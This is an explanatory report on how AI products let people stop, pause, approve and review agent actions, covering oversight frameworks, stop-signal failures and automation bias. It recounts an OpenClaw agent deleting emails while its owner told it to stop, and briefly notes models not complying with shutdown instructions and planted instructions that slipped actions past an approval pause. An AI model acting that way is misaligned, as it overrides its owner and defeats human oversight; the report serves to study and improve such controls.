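# Human control in AI products: stopping, approving, withdrawing consent and keeping records

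## What does it mean for a person to stay in control of an AI product?

An AI product is software that uses a machine-learning model to write, advise or act on someone's behalf. Some products only produce text, which a person can use or throw away. Others also use tools to take actions such as editing files, sending email, filling in forms and running programs. To stay in control of either kind, a person needs both human agency and human oversight, which policy documents usually mention together. Agency means making informed choices of one's own, and oversight means being able to watch a system, correct it and halt it.

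In European policy, the pairing of human agency with oversight dates to April 2019, when an expert group that the European Commission had set up in 2018 presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The guidelines list "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements, ahead of technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal well-being and accountability. They were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act later made oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

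A year after the guidelines, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, turned each requirement into questions that developers could ask about their own products. The questions on agency concern the user's judgement, such as whether people might rely on the system too much, become attached to it, or mistake an algorithm's decision for a human one. The questions on oversight are more mechanical, such as whether the overseers have been trained and whether there is a "stop button" or some other way to abort an operation safely. A product can satisfy one set without satisfying the other. For example, an email program with a working stop button may still rank messages so that its owner never learns what she is missing. An owner may also know exactly what the program is doing but have no way to stop it.

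### An assistant tidies an inbox

Suppose the owner of a crowded inbox asks an email assistant to tidy it by archiving newsletters, deleting old promotions and answering meeting invitations. The model inside the assistant only produces text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. Instead, it can write a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for one operation, such as a search for every message from a certain shop. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, checks the request against the permission rules and either carries it out or rejects it. The harness then adds the result to the model's next input, and the model produces another request. This cycle repeats until the task is done or the system needs an answer from the owner.

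An agent is an AI system that takes actions in this way. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that an agent works in a loop, directing its own steps and use of tools, whereas older software followed a script.

People use the word "harness" in two senses. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines it as the infrastructure that mediates between a model's output and external action. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, which can include a written instruction never to submit an expense claim without the user's confirmation. An instruction is more text for the model to process, and the model may fail to follow it, whereas a rule in the harness's code that blocks deletion applies whatever the model produces. When a vendor promises that its assistant "always asks first",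 the buyer should find out whether code enforces this or the model has only been instructed to do it.

The controls are in different parts of the software. In Liu's eight-layer breakdown, approval gates and allow-or-deny rules belong to one layer, step limits and stop conditions to another, session records to a third, and the screen from which a person interrupts the agent to a fourth. Engineers build these separately, so a product can keep excellent records and still have a poor way to stop the agent.

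For the owner of the inbox, it is more useful to order the controls by time. Before the assistant acts, she gives consent by connecting her account and deciding what it may access. Anthropic's apps let users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so the assistant can read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. "Always allow" is a standing permission, while "needs approval" produces an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. Some products also offer plan approval, in which she reads and accepts the whole plan before work starts.

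Once the agent is running, the user can stop it, or pause it if the product can resume where it left off. After the agent has acted, her remaining controls are undo, which puts messages back, and the log, which shows what was moved and who decided to move it.

Each control is limited by when it is used. When the owner approves an action, she relies on a description of what the software will do. A stop has to take effect before the software finishes, and it can't recall messages already sent. She can undo the archiving of a newsletter but not a reply that a client has read. The log can't restore anything, though without it she may not know what to restore. Consent is the exception on timing, because she can withdraw it before, during or after the work. Withdrawal ends future access but doesn't reverse past actions.

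### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents use their own terms for how closely a person follows a system. The High-Level Expert Group on AI defines a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. The group let developers select more than one of these categories.

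The inbox example shows how much these definitions leave open. If the assistant makes a decision about each of two thousand messages, a human is in the loop as long as the owner could step in on each decision, even if she never does. She can also be in command without watching any of this, by ruling that the assistant may sort newsletters but must never touch mail from her doctor.

"On the loop" causes the most confusion because common usage has drifted from the European wording. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) summarises terminology in which a human on the loop is a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary, and a system without such a person runs with the human out of the loop. This supervisor must be able to stop the system while it is running. The expert group's definition mentions intervention only in the design cycle, followed by monitoring. Two companies could therefore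 both claim to have a human on the loop when only one of them has someone who can stop a run in progress.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, human feedback serves as training material. A person using an AI agent now has all three roles, while also being the customer trying to get something done. Unlike pilots and weapons officers, this person has neither training nor a defined post.

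### Five roles for the user

A finer scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who classify agents by what is left for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. (They also use "agency", but for an agent's capacity to form an intention and act on it, which is a different matter from the human agency of the European guidelines.) Their own example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. In the inbox, the five roles would look roughly like this:

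| Level and role | What happens in the inbox | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The owner sorts her mail and calls on the assistant for a summary or a suggested folder | The whole workflow; the assistant acts only when she invokes it or approves its suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | She and the assistant share a plan; she answers clients, it handles newsletters | She can edit the plan and the assistant's work, and take over at any time |
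| 3. Consultant | The assistant plans and sorts, and asks her which senders matter | She can pause it, comment and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | The assistant works alone and returns for a password or before a permanent deletion | She resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5. Observer | The assistant keeps the inbox tidy by itself while she reads an activity log | An emergency off-switch |

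Feng and colleagues hold the model, tools and environment constant across all five levels to support their main argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. Sufficient capability is therefore not, by itself, a reason to remove the user. They do allow for cases at the top of the scale where a user's intervention would make the result worse, for instance when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

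At the second level, the person is a collaborator who can take over the work, while at the third they are a consultant who can only send the agent messages about it and hope that it incorporates them properly.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly fell between levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Many products cover a range of levels. In HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, the customer works at levels 1 to 3 while setting up an agent, which can then run at level 5 whenever a database record changes. A single chat window can also both answer questions and act on websites, so its user may change roles without noticing.

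Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop option. Feng and colleagues give even the observer, the most passive role on their scale, an off-switch, so those four products offered users less documented control than an observer has. Staufer and colleagues based these findings on public documents, demos and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved.

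Mitchell and colleagues object that schemes of this kind describe how the user's role changes but leave out the mental work it involves. An approver must judge each request as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done, keep track of its plan and anticipate what could go wrong, all after a period when she wasn't following along. Yet on the scale, she has less to do than a collaborator. The objection is a good one because the five roles describe which controls a user has, but not whether she can use them.

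### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They say a person can reliably reduce risk only if some action open to her would avert the harm (causal power), she knows about the harm and the action (epistemic access), she can decide on the action and follow through (self-control), and she wants to do so (fitting intentions). They consider an overseer effective if and only if she meets all four conditions to the degree that the situation demands.

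Give the inbox assistant a large red Stop button and a prompt before every bulk action. Any of the four can still fail.

A stop button may halt the model while a bulk deletion already sent to the mail server runs to the end. The owner then lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options". Their examples include stop buttons that malfunction and overseer actions that a workplace disregards by default. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, gives an example of a pseudo-option created by an institution in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). When an algorithm set British school grades in 2020, the exam regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had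 predicted.

Now suppose the button works, and the prompt reads "Archive 212 messages?" above two buttons, Allow and Refuse. One of the 212 is a notice from her landlord. She can refuse, but she has no way of knowing that she should. A list of senders would help, and so would a filter that sets aside the obvious newsletters and shows her only the doubtful cases. A reassuring explanation might not help. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in written cases. When a wrong machine recommendation came with a simple, easily read explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

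Self-control fails when a user gets her fortieth prompt at midnight and presses Allow before reading it. Sterz and colleagues have in mind people who are exhausted, or whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, who was there to take over from the automation, was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators faulted both her distraction and a system design that did too little to detect it and keep her engaged.

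The EDPS adopts the four conditions but restates this condition as "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. This shifts the focus from the overseer's state of mind to what her employer allows. In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, advisers had the formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into categories of support. But they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. These obstacles could count as a lack of self-control or of causal power. Sterz and colleagues concede that which condition an obstacle affects often depends on context. Their scheme is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a taxonomy.

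Intentions are the condition that an interface can do least about. An employee with orders to empty a company inbox by Friday may read and understand every prompt and still approve it. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, had the same problem on a national scale. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but management wanted volume. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers who make the work motivating and satisfying may also make good intentions more likely.

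According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, though not necessarily legally liable. On this account, the owner who allowed the archiving of 212 unseen messages does not bear full responsibility for the missed notice, because the prompt left out what she needed to know. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. The experiment measured feelings in a single drone task, and the result may not carry over to email. Still, a company that adds an Allow button to shift blame onto its users should not expect them to accept the blame.

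Sterz and colleagues wrote about a designated overseer whose job is to catch the system's mistakes. They warn of role conflict when that person also relies on the system to make decisions, as when a hiring manager must both check a ranking for fairness and pick the best candidates from it. In a consumer product, that conflict is normal. Someone who asks an assistant to manage her inbox does so because she doesn't want to go through her mail, but she can't give an informed answer to "Archive 212 messages?" without going through at least some of it.

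## How do stop and pause controls work, and why do they fail?

Engineers defined "stop" for machines long before software agents existed. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. According to Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, a category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power available afterwards. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives matching definitions from NFPA 79, the American standard.

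The categories concern motors, but they carry over to software fairly well:

| Category | In a machine | In an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the machine coasts to rest | The operating system kills the program in the middle of whatever it was doing |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | The harness gives running tools a moment to finish or back out, then ends them |
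| 2 | The machine halts and the power stays on | The harness starts no new step but keeps the session open, so the work can resume |

Category 1 exists because braking can require power. Some equipment, such as the magnetic chuck that holds a workpiece in place, also has to stay on during a stop. An agent may similarly need its network connection. If the inbox assistant has sent a mail server a request to delete two thousand messages, the harness needs that connection to request cancellation, and if it shuts down first, the deletion continues.

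OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes orders through messaging apps, had a category 0 stop (an immediate cut-off) where its users needed category 1 (an orderly shutdown first). According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35667* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, versions before 2026.3.24 responded to the chat command "!stop" by killing processes immediately. This could corrupt data and skip security clean-up. The entry describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but owners who used the command normally ran the same risk. An immediate kill is still sometimes the right choice, such as when an agent is halfway through deleting a folder and would otherwise delete the rest.

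A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop. Its second edition, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2006), requires that a single human action can trigger the stop, and that the stop is always available and overrides every other function. The stop must not create new hazards, and the operator should not have to think through the consequences before pressing the button. After a stop, no start command may work until someone resets the device by hand. The reset doesn't start the machine. In a diagram from the first edition (ISO, 1996), the machinery "can be restarted" at that point.

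These rules are hard to meet in software because an agent has no single power supply to cut. Parts of it may run on the vendor's servers, on the user's computer and in any outside services it has contacted.

### The path of a stop signal

When the owner of the inbox presses Stop while her assistant is archiving old mail, the signal starts in the interface as a click, a keystroke or a chat message and has to reach the harness. *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a failure at about this point in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Clicking Stop Task had no visible effect and produced no message, and the user had to force-quit the leftover processes. This is one person's report, and the fault may have occurred after the signal reached the harness, but the user had no way to tell from the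 screen.

Once the stop signal arrives, the harness must start nothing new. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) makes this testable by requiring that no new tool runs and no new request goes to the model after a stop. Meeting this rule takes some care because the harness may also be holding queued messages, unanswered approval prompts and retries of failed requests. Joshi checked his own desktop harness, Crewroom, against a list of 30 requirements. Crewroom had passed its tests of the core stop rule, but it failed the full requirement on stopping, along with 13 others. Joshi was the only rater and assessed only one product, but he had little reason to underrate his own work.

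Text generation is the easiest thing to stop. The harness closes its connection to the model, and no more text appears. This is enough for a chatbot without tools. In an agent, closing the connection may leave a half-written tool call, and Joshi's list of failures includes a harness that runs it anyway. To save time, some harnesses also start simple reads before the model has finished its reply, so a command can keep running after the harness has discarded the reply that contained it.

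A tool call already in progress is harder to stop because the work often runs in someone else's software. Most systems rely on the tool to cooperate. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that passes a cancellation token, a flag that requests a stop, to tools that support it. Other tools carry on. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, also has a cancel message, but a comparison of agent frameworks in *Airlock* (2026) notes that the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". In AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, some tools stop on request while others run to the end. *Airlock* finds that, in general, only killing a process forces it to stop.

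*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measured how often cooperation fails in six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests replaced the AI models with small programs whose only action was to add a line to a log, which showed exactly when each action took effect. If a stop works, no line should appear after the framework has reported that the run is over.

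Many tools run on a worker thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the main one. When the user cancels, the framework may stop waiting for the thread without stopping the thread itself, which then goes on to send the email or take the payment. Khan found these late actions in every framework that let him set up a tool this way. Timeouts, which are meant to stop a tool after a set time, had a similar problem. Some frameworks reported that time was up, but the action still went through afterwards. One framework didn't allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't cancel, which is less convenient for developers but doesn't lead them to expect a stop that won't happen.

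Tools can also leave background processes running. When an agent runs a command, the harness usually starts a shell, which starts the command as a separate process. In June 2026, awschmeder (2026), a contributor to the coding agent Zoo Code, reported in *fix(terminal): kill entire process group on Stop* that Stop killed only the shell and left the command running. The proposed fix was to kill the whole process group, including the command.

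Stopping a background process in OpenClaw is harder than pressing a stop button. *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, one of the project's help pages, advises users to ask the agent to run a kill command containing the process's session number. Users must know that the process exists, find its number and rely on the model to do as they ask.

An agent working on a large job may start other agents, called sub-agents. OpenClaw's "/stop" command ends the current run, clears the queue, stops the run's sub-agents and reports how many it stopped. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, recently interrupted sub-agents resume automatically when the program restarts, in some cases even after a forced kill. This is useful after a power cut, but if someone killed the program because a sub-agent was doing damage, that sub-agent may resume when the program restarts. The manual reset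 rule in ISO 13850 is meant to prevent this behaviour.

Scheduled tasks can outlast all of these controls because they may not be running when the stop happens. In February 2026 Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its general-purpose desktop agent. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes in *11 posts tagged "openclaw"* (2026), Cowork skips a task if the computer is asleep and runs it automatically once the computer wakes, so closing the laptop lid only postpones the task.

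For the inbox to reach a safe state, each of these parts must stop, and nothing should restart until the owner allows it. Any operation that the stop interrupted must finish, be rolled back or be shown as incomplete, and the owner needs to know which happened. Joshi points out that if the harness doesn't record why a run ended, a run that finished looks the same as one that died. *Agentao*'s harness logs each cancelled call as cancelled and adds a note to the conversation so that the model doesn't try the same thing another way when work resumes. The owner can recall messages that have already been sent only if the mail service offers undo.

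### Pausing, redirecting and taking over

Besides stopping or pausing an agent, a person can redirect it by changing its instructions while it runs. They can also take over the work, which is safe only if the agent has stopped using the same files or web page.

Users can easily mistake redirecting an agent for stopping it, because both can begin with a typed message. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal, treats anything the user types during a task as steering and considers it as part of that task. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes two settings for its coding agent. By default, a message goes into the work in progress, while the other setting holds it until that work is finished. Under either setting, typing "hold on" sends the model a message that it may well follow, but the harness doesn't halt the agent.

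Staufer and colleagues found that users of Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, two agents that operate a web browser, could not easily intervene or steer once they had sent a request. By contrast, five of the 30 products in their index had a "watch mode" that let users follow critical actions live.

Pausing is harder to build than stopping. Khan found that in all five frameworks that could pause before an action to get a person's approval, the pause covered only its own branch of the work, so other actions could go ahead. Suppose the inbox assistant requests two actions in a single step, emailing a client and deleting the old thread, and the email needs the owner's approval. The framework pauses the email, but the deletion can go ahead. The owner's screen may show the run as paused while it is still changing her mailbox.

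It is less clear how often this matters in practice. When Khan connected real models to unmodified frameworks, the leak occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which a model proposed the risky pair of actions side by side. In a separate measurement, leading models produced such plans up to 14% of the time, depending on the task. But on a standard set of simulated customer-service jobs, they made their changes one at a time and the leak did not occur. Khan also triggered the leak reliably, as an attacker could, by planting instructions in material that the agent processed.

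Resuming after a pause can also repeat completed actions. LangGraph resumes by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning, so an email that went out earlier in that step goes out again. LangGraph's documentation warns developers about this. Three of the other frameworks kept track of finished work and didn't repeat it.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through before it can affect anything. During a pause, the gate holds all of the run's actions, and after a cancellation it rejects them. It blocked every failure he had measured and added about a thousandth of a second per change. The guarantee holds only if every action goes through the gate, and a tool that writes directly to a shared folder could bypass it.

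### The OpenClaw inbox incident

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, posted screenshots of an OpenClaw agent clearing out her inbox while she tried to stop it. She had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. In compaction, the software running the agent replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to stay within the model's length limit. According to Yue, the summary left out her instruction (quoted in Willison, 2026).

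That instruction seems to have existed only as text in the conversation. Joshi's checklist requires the harness to restore the rules from their original source after a summary, instead of relying on the summary to contain them. A rule in code that blocked deletion would not have needed restoring.

The screenshots show that Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had not stopped until she killed all the processes on the machine.

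Accounts of the damage differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails, while an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of messages. Yue's message to the agent refers to it "deleting my emails", so it had probably deleted some, but the number is uncertain.

ISO 13850 addresses part of the problem Yue had. Some factory machines have a portable control unit with its own stop button, and under the standard, designers should prevent confusion between units that are connected and units that aren't. Yue's phone was connected in the sense that her messages went through, but it wasn't working as a stop control, and nothing in the chat window showed her that.

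### Stop phrases and ordinary messages

OpenClaw's source code suggests why the messages failed. The harness compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases. If it finds a match, it aborts the run without involving the model. Otherwise, it passes the message to the model as ordinary text. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the code change that lengthened the list, shows that it had six entries before the incident: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". A message had to consist of one of those words and nothing else, so "Stop" would have matched but "STOP OPENCLAW" did not.

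Messages that didn't match went into a queue. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a spin-off project's copy of OpenClaw's January documentation, shows that the default setting held them until the current run ended, then delivered them together. If Yue was using the defaults, the model would have received her orders to stop only after it had finished deleting. It probably hadn't yet received any of her messages, although reports of the incident describe an agent that ignored its owner.

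The project responded within days with a code change that added 14 stop phrases, among them "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and made the harness ignore punctuation at the end of a message. "Do not do that" was still missing, and one of the accompanying tests checked that it would not trigger a stop. However, the release notes for the next version, OpenClaw (2026), do include it, along with stop words in several other languages. That version came out on 25 February, according to the OpenClaw (2026) release feed, two days after Yue's post. Three of her four messages would now halt the run, but the fourth, a question, would not.

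A longer list of stop phrases still has gaps. The whole message must match a phrase on the list, so "stop deleting my emails" goes to the model as ordinary text. The developers can't treat every message containing "stop" as a stop command, because "stop the newsletters from this shop" is a normal task for an email assistant. The current help page no longer lists "wait", which many people would type to pause the assistant. A button or a fixed command such as "/stop" avoids this ambiguity, but the owner has to remember in a panic that it exists.

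Designers also have to decide who may stop an agent. In a factory, it makes sense to let anyone nearby hit the red button, but an agent that accepts chat messages may receive them from strangers. GitLab's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), a security advisory from March, warned that unauthorised senders could set off OpenClaw's stop phrases. A false stop usually does less harm than a missed one, but a business that depends on its agent can't let every stranger who messages it switch it off.

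OpenClaw has since changed how it handles ordinary messages too. By default, they no longer wait for the run to end. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness passes them to the model at its next step, after any tool call already running has finished. If the model had requested several calls to run one after another, the harness skips those that haven't started, but if it had requested them in parallel, they all run. Users of the web interface can click "Send now" to interrupt certain tools sooner. A message like Yue's would therefore reach the model much faster today than in February.

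The same documentation cautions, however, that a plain-language request to stop "does not confirm that the active turn stopped", whereas the stop command takes a separate path and reports what it achieved. In tests, models have not always complied with instructions to shut down, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation.

### Which products document a stop

OpenClaw's code is open, so outsiders can trace what its stop command does. Most commercial agents are closed, and the broadest evidence about them is the 2025 AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could act with little supervision, could be used without programming and had either a large following or a major company behind them. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, including one on emergency stops, and a colleague checked every entry. Developers had four weeks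 to send corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

The researchers did not test the products, so their count of 20 with a way to pause or stop is based only on documentation. A documented stop button could still fail at any point between the screen and a scheduled job, and a product might have a working button that its documentation doesn't mention. The four products that ran autonomously with no documented stop were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. The published totals leave six products in neither group.

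On the enterprise platforms Breeze, watsonx and n8n, agents can start on their own when an email arrives or a record changes. A button that stops the current run would be of limited use because the next email would start another, so the business needs a way to switch off the trigger.

Staufer and colleagues found that some enterprise platforms offered only two options, stopping every agent or withdrawing the deployment altogether. A manager who sees one agent sending wrong invoices would also have to shut down the agents that answer customers and schedule deliveries, so she may hesitate. ISO 13850 is meant to prevent this hesitation by sparing the operator from having to weigh the consequences of stopping.

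The count also leaves out any stop control that vendors have added since the end of 2025. *Airlock*'s comparison, from November 2026, shows that gaps remain in the frameworks and protocols underneath such products. CrewAI had limits on running time and on the number of steps, but no stop or cancel function. Unlike the all-or-nothing platforms, A2A, a protocol through which agents from different companies hand work to each other, let an operator cancel one task at a time but had no command to cancel them all. It also did not guarantee that cancelling a single task would succeed.

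## What happens when a person accepts or rejects an AI suggestion?

A suggestion has no effect until a person accepts it, so she can refuse it by ignoring it, whereas a stop control acts on software that is already doing something. If the inbox assistant only drafted replies for its owner to send, a bad draft would do no harm as long as she noticed the problem. People often miss bad suggestions, and the product's design affects how often.

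### Five designs compared

Inline code completion shows suggested code in grey ahead of the programmer's cursor, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke or dismisses it by continuing to type. Change-by-change review marks an AI's edits to existing files in colour, with buttons to accept or reject each one. Tracked changes work in much the same way for prose in a word processor. Some tools draft a reply to an incoming message, which the person who received the message edits and sends. Some hospitals use drafted replies to answer messages from patients. Hospitals also use ambient AI tools, which draft a clinical note from a recorded conversation between patient and clinician, for the clinician to sign.

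| Design | When the AI's text takes effect | What one click covers | Where the person edits it | What counts as acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | On acceptance | One completion, often several lines | In the file, after accepting | A keystroke |
| Change-by-change review | Often at once, unless the person undoes it | One edit, one file or everything | In the file, or by asking the AI again | Clicking "Keep", and sometimes doing nothing |
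| Tracked changes | Marked in the text until someone decides | One change or all of them | In the text | Clicking "Accept" |
| Drafted reply | On sending | One message | In the message box, before sending | Sending |
| Clinical note | On signing | One section to insert, the whole note to sign | In the patient's record, before signing | A signature |

In code review, unlike in the other cases, the AI's edits can take effect before the person accepts them. According to *Review and revert agent changes*, part of the documentation for the widely used code editor Visual Studio Code, pending edits are already saved to disk when the programmer reviews them. If she runs her program, she is running the AI's version. These edits are not strictly suggestions, and in March 2025 GitHub (2025) announced that the buttons would read "Keep" and "Undo" to "better reflect what's happening". But Visual Studio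 Code's tutorial *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* says that the edits "are not saved until you explicitly accept them". A programmer who believes the tutorial could test the AI's edits without realizing it, because she hasn't yet accepted them.

The default matters most when the programmer does nothing. A completion disappears if she ignores it, but an edit stays in the file. Visual Studio Code can also count an edit as kept when nobody has looked at it. One older mode, due for removal in February 2027, can keep pending edits automatically after a delay unless the programmer hovers over the controls to stop the countdown. The editor also treats edits as kept once she selects the file for her next commit, a saved version of the project.

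Users can usually choose how many changes to accept or reject with one click. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot's edits describes buttons for a single passage, a file or all files at once. With small units, the Visual Studio Code tutorial explains, a programmer can keep nine correct changes and undo a tenth that is wrong. This works less well when the changes depend on each other. If one edit renames a function and another calls it by the new name, undoing only one of them breaks the program. "Undo all" avoids that problem, but it may miss changes that an agent made by running a command or a script, because the editor lists only changes made with certain editing tools.

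In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and almost always had to edit them before sending, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which found 35 studies of such drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies in primary care. Doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time on replying and sent longer messages. In the examples given, they kept the AI's pleasantries and changed the substance.

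Clinicians who sign AI-drafted notes also mostly correct content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed notes from 200 visits and found that edits to facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%) or symptoms (30.3%), were more common than edits to terminology (11.6%) or style (7.2%). Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians at a Californian health system why they made such changes. One draft had recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's. Another clinician complained that the tool wrote a diagnosis as definite when the clinician had said "possibly".

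When a clinician signs an AI-drafted note, she also approves any mistakes she missed. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the tool transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Anyone reading the note would catch that. At the same clinic, the tool wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's draft after a patient mentioned having had cancer. That error is more dangerous because it looks like something a doctor might write. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that clinicians may check a draft less closely when it is as fluent as their own notes.

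### Guidance since 2019

Early guidance dealt mainly with making bad suggestions easy to get rid of. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed more than 150 recommendations from research and industry into 18. Guideline 8 is to make unwanted AI services easy to dismiss or ignore, and Guideline 9 is to make it easy to "edit, refine, or recover" when the AI is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, customers could dismiss a feature in an online shop by scrolling past it. In another, a voice assistant made corrections easy by displaying each new reminder with the words "Tap to Edit".

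Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners look for examples and violations of the guidelines in 20 popular products. This tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant to many kinds of product, but not whether people made better decisions with products that followed them. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* advises against using the list as a simple checklist and says that new capabilities may require more guidelines.

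Easy dismissal and correction help users who already know that the AI is wrong, while more recent guidance addresses users who don't. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends friction, such as an extra click or a disclaimer, to slow people down at critical decisions. Cohoon (2026), a user-experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, advises designers to show output in the form easiest to judge. For instance, an AI summary of recent research should come with quotations and links to the papers. Mitchell and colleagues complain that products tell users to "double-check" the output but offer almost nothing to help them do it.

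Adding friction can conflict with the 2019 advice. A confirmation box on every suggestion slows down rejection as much as acceptance, and people may learn to click through it. Designers can better follow both kinds of guidance by adding friction only to acceptance, and only where a mistake would be serious.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. It is easiest to measure in medical imaging, where researchers can choose cases with known answers and plant errors in the advice.

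*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
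|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was good, so testing them only with good advice would not have shown how differently they handled bad advice. The percentages are not error rates for real clinics, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose both its error rate and the run of correct answers at the start.

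A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience protected readers completely here but only partly in the mammogram study, though with so few readers the difference could be chance. In both studies, the advice misled the least experienced readers most, who also have the most to gain from good advice.

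### Deciding before seeing the advice

One explanation for these results is anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. One remedy is to have people form their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, which covers designs that interrupt quick acceptance and push people to think as they decide.

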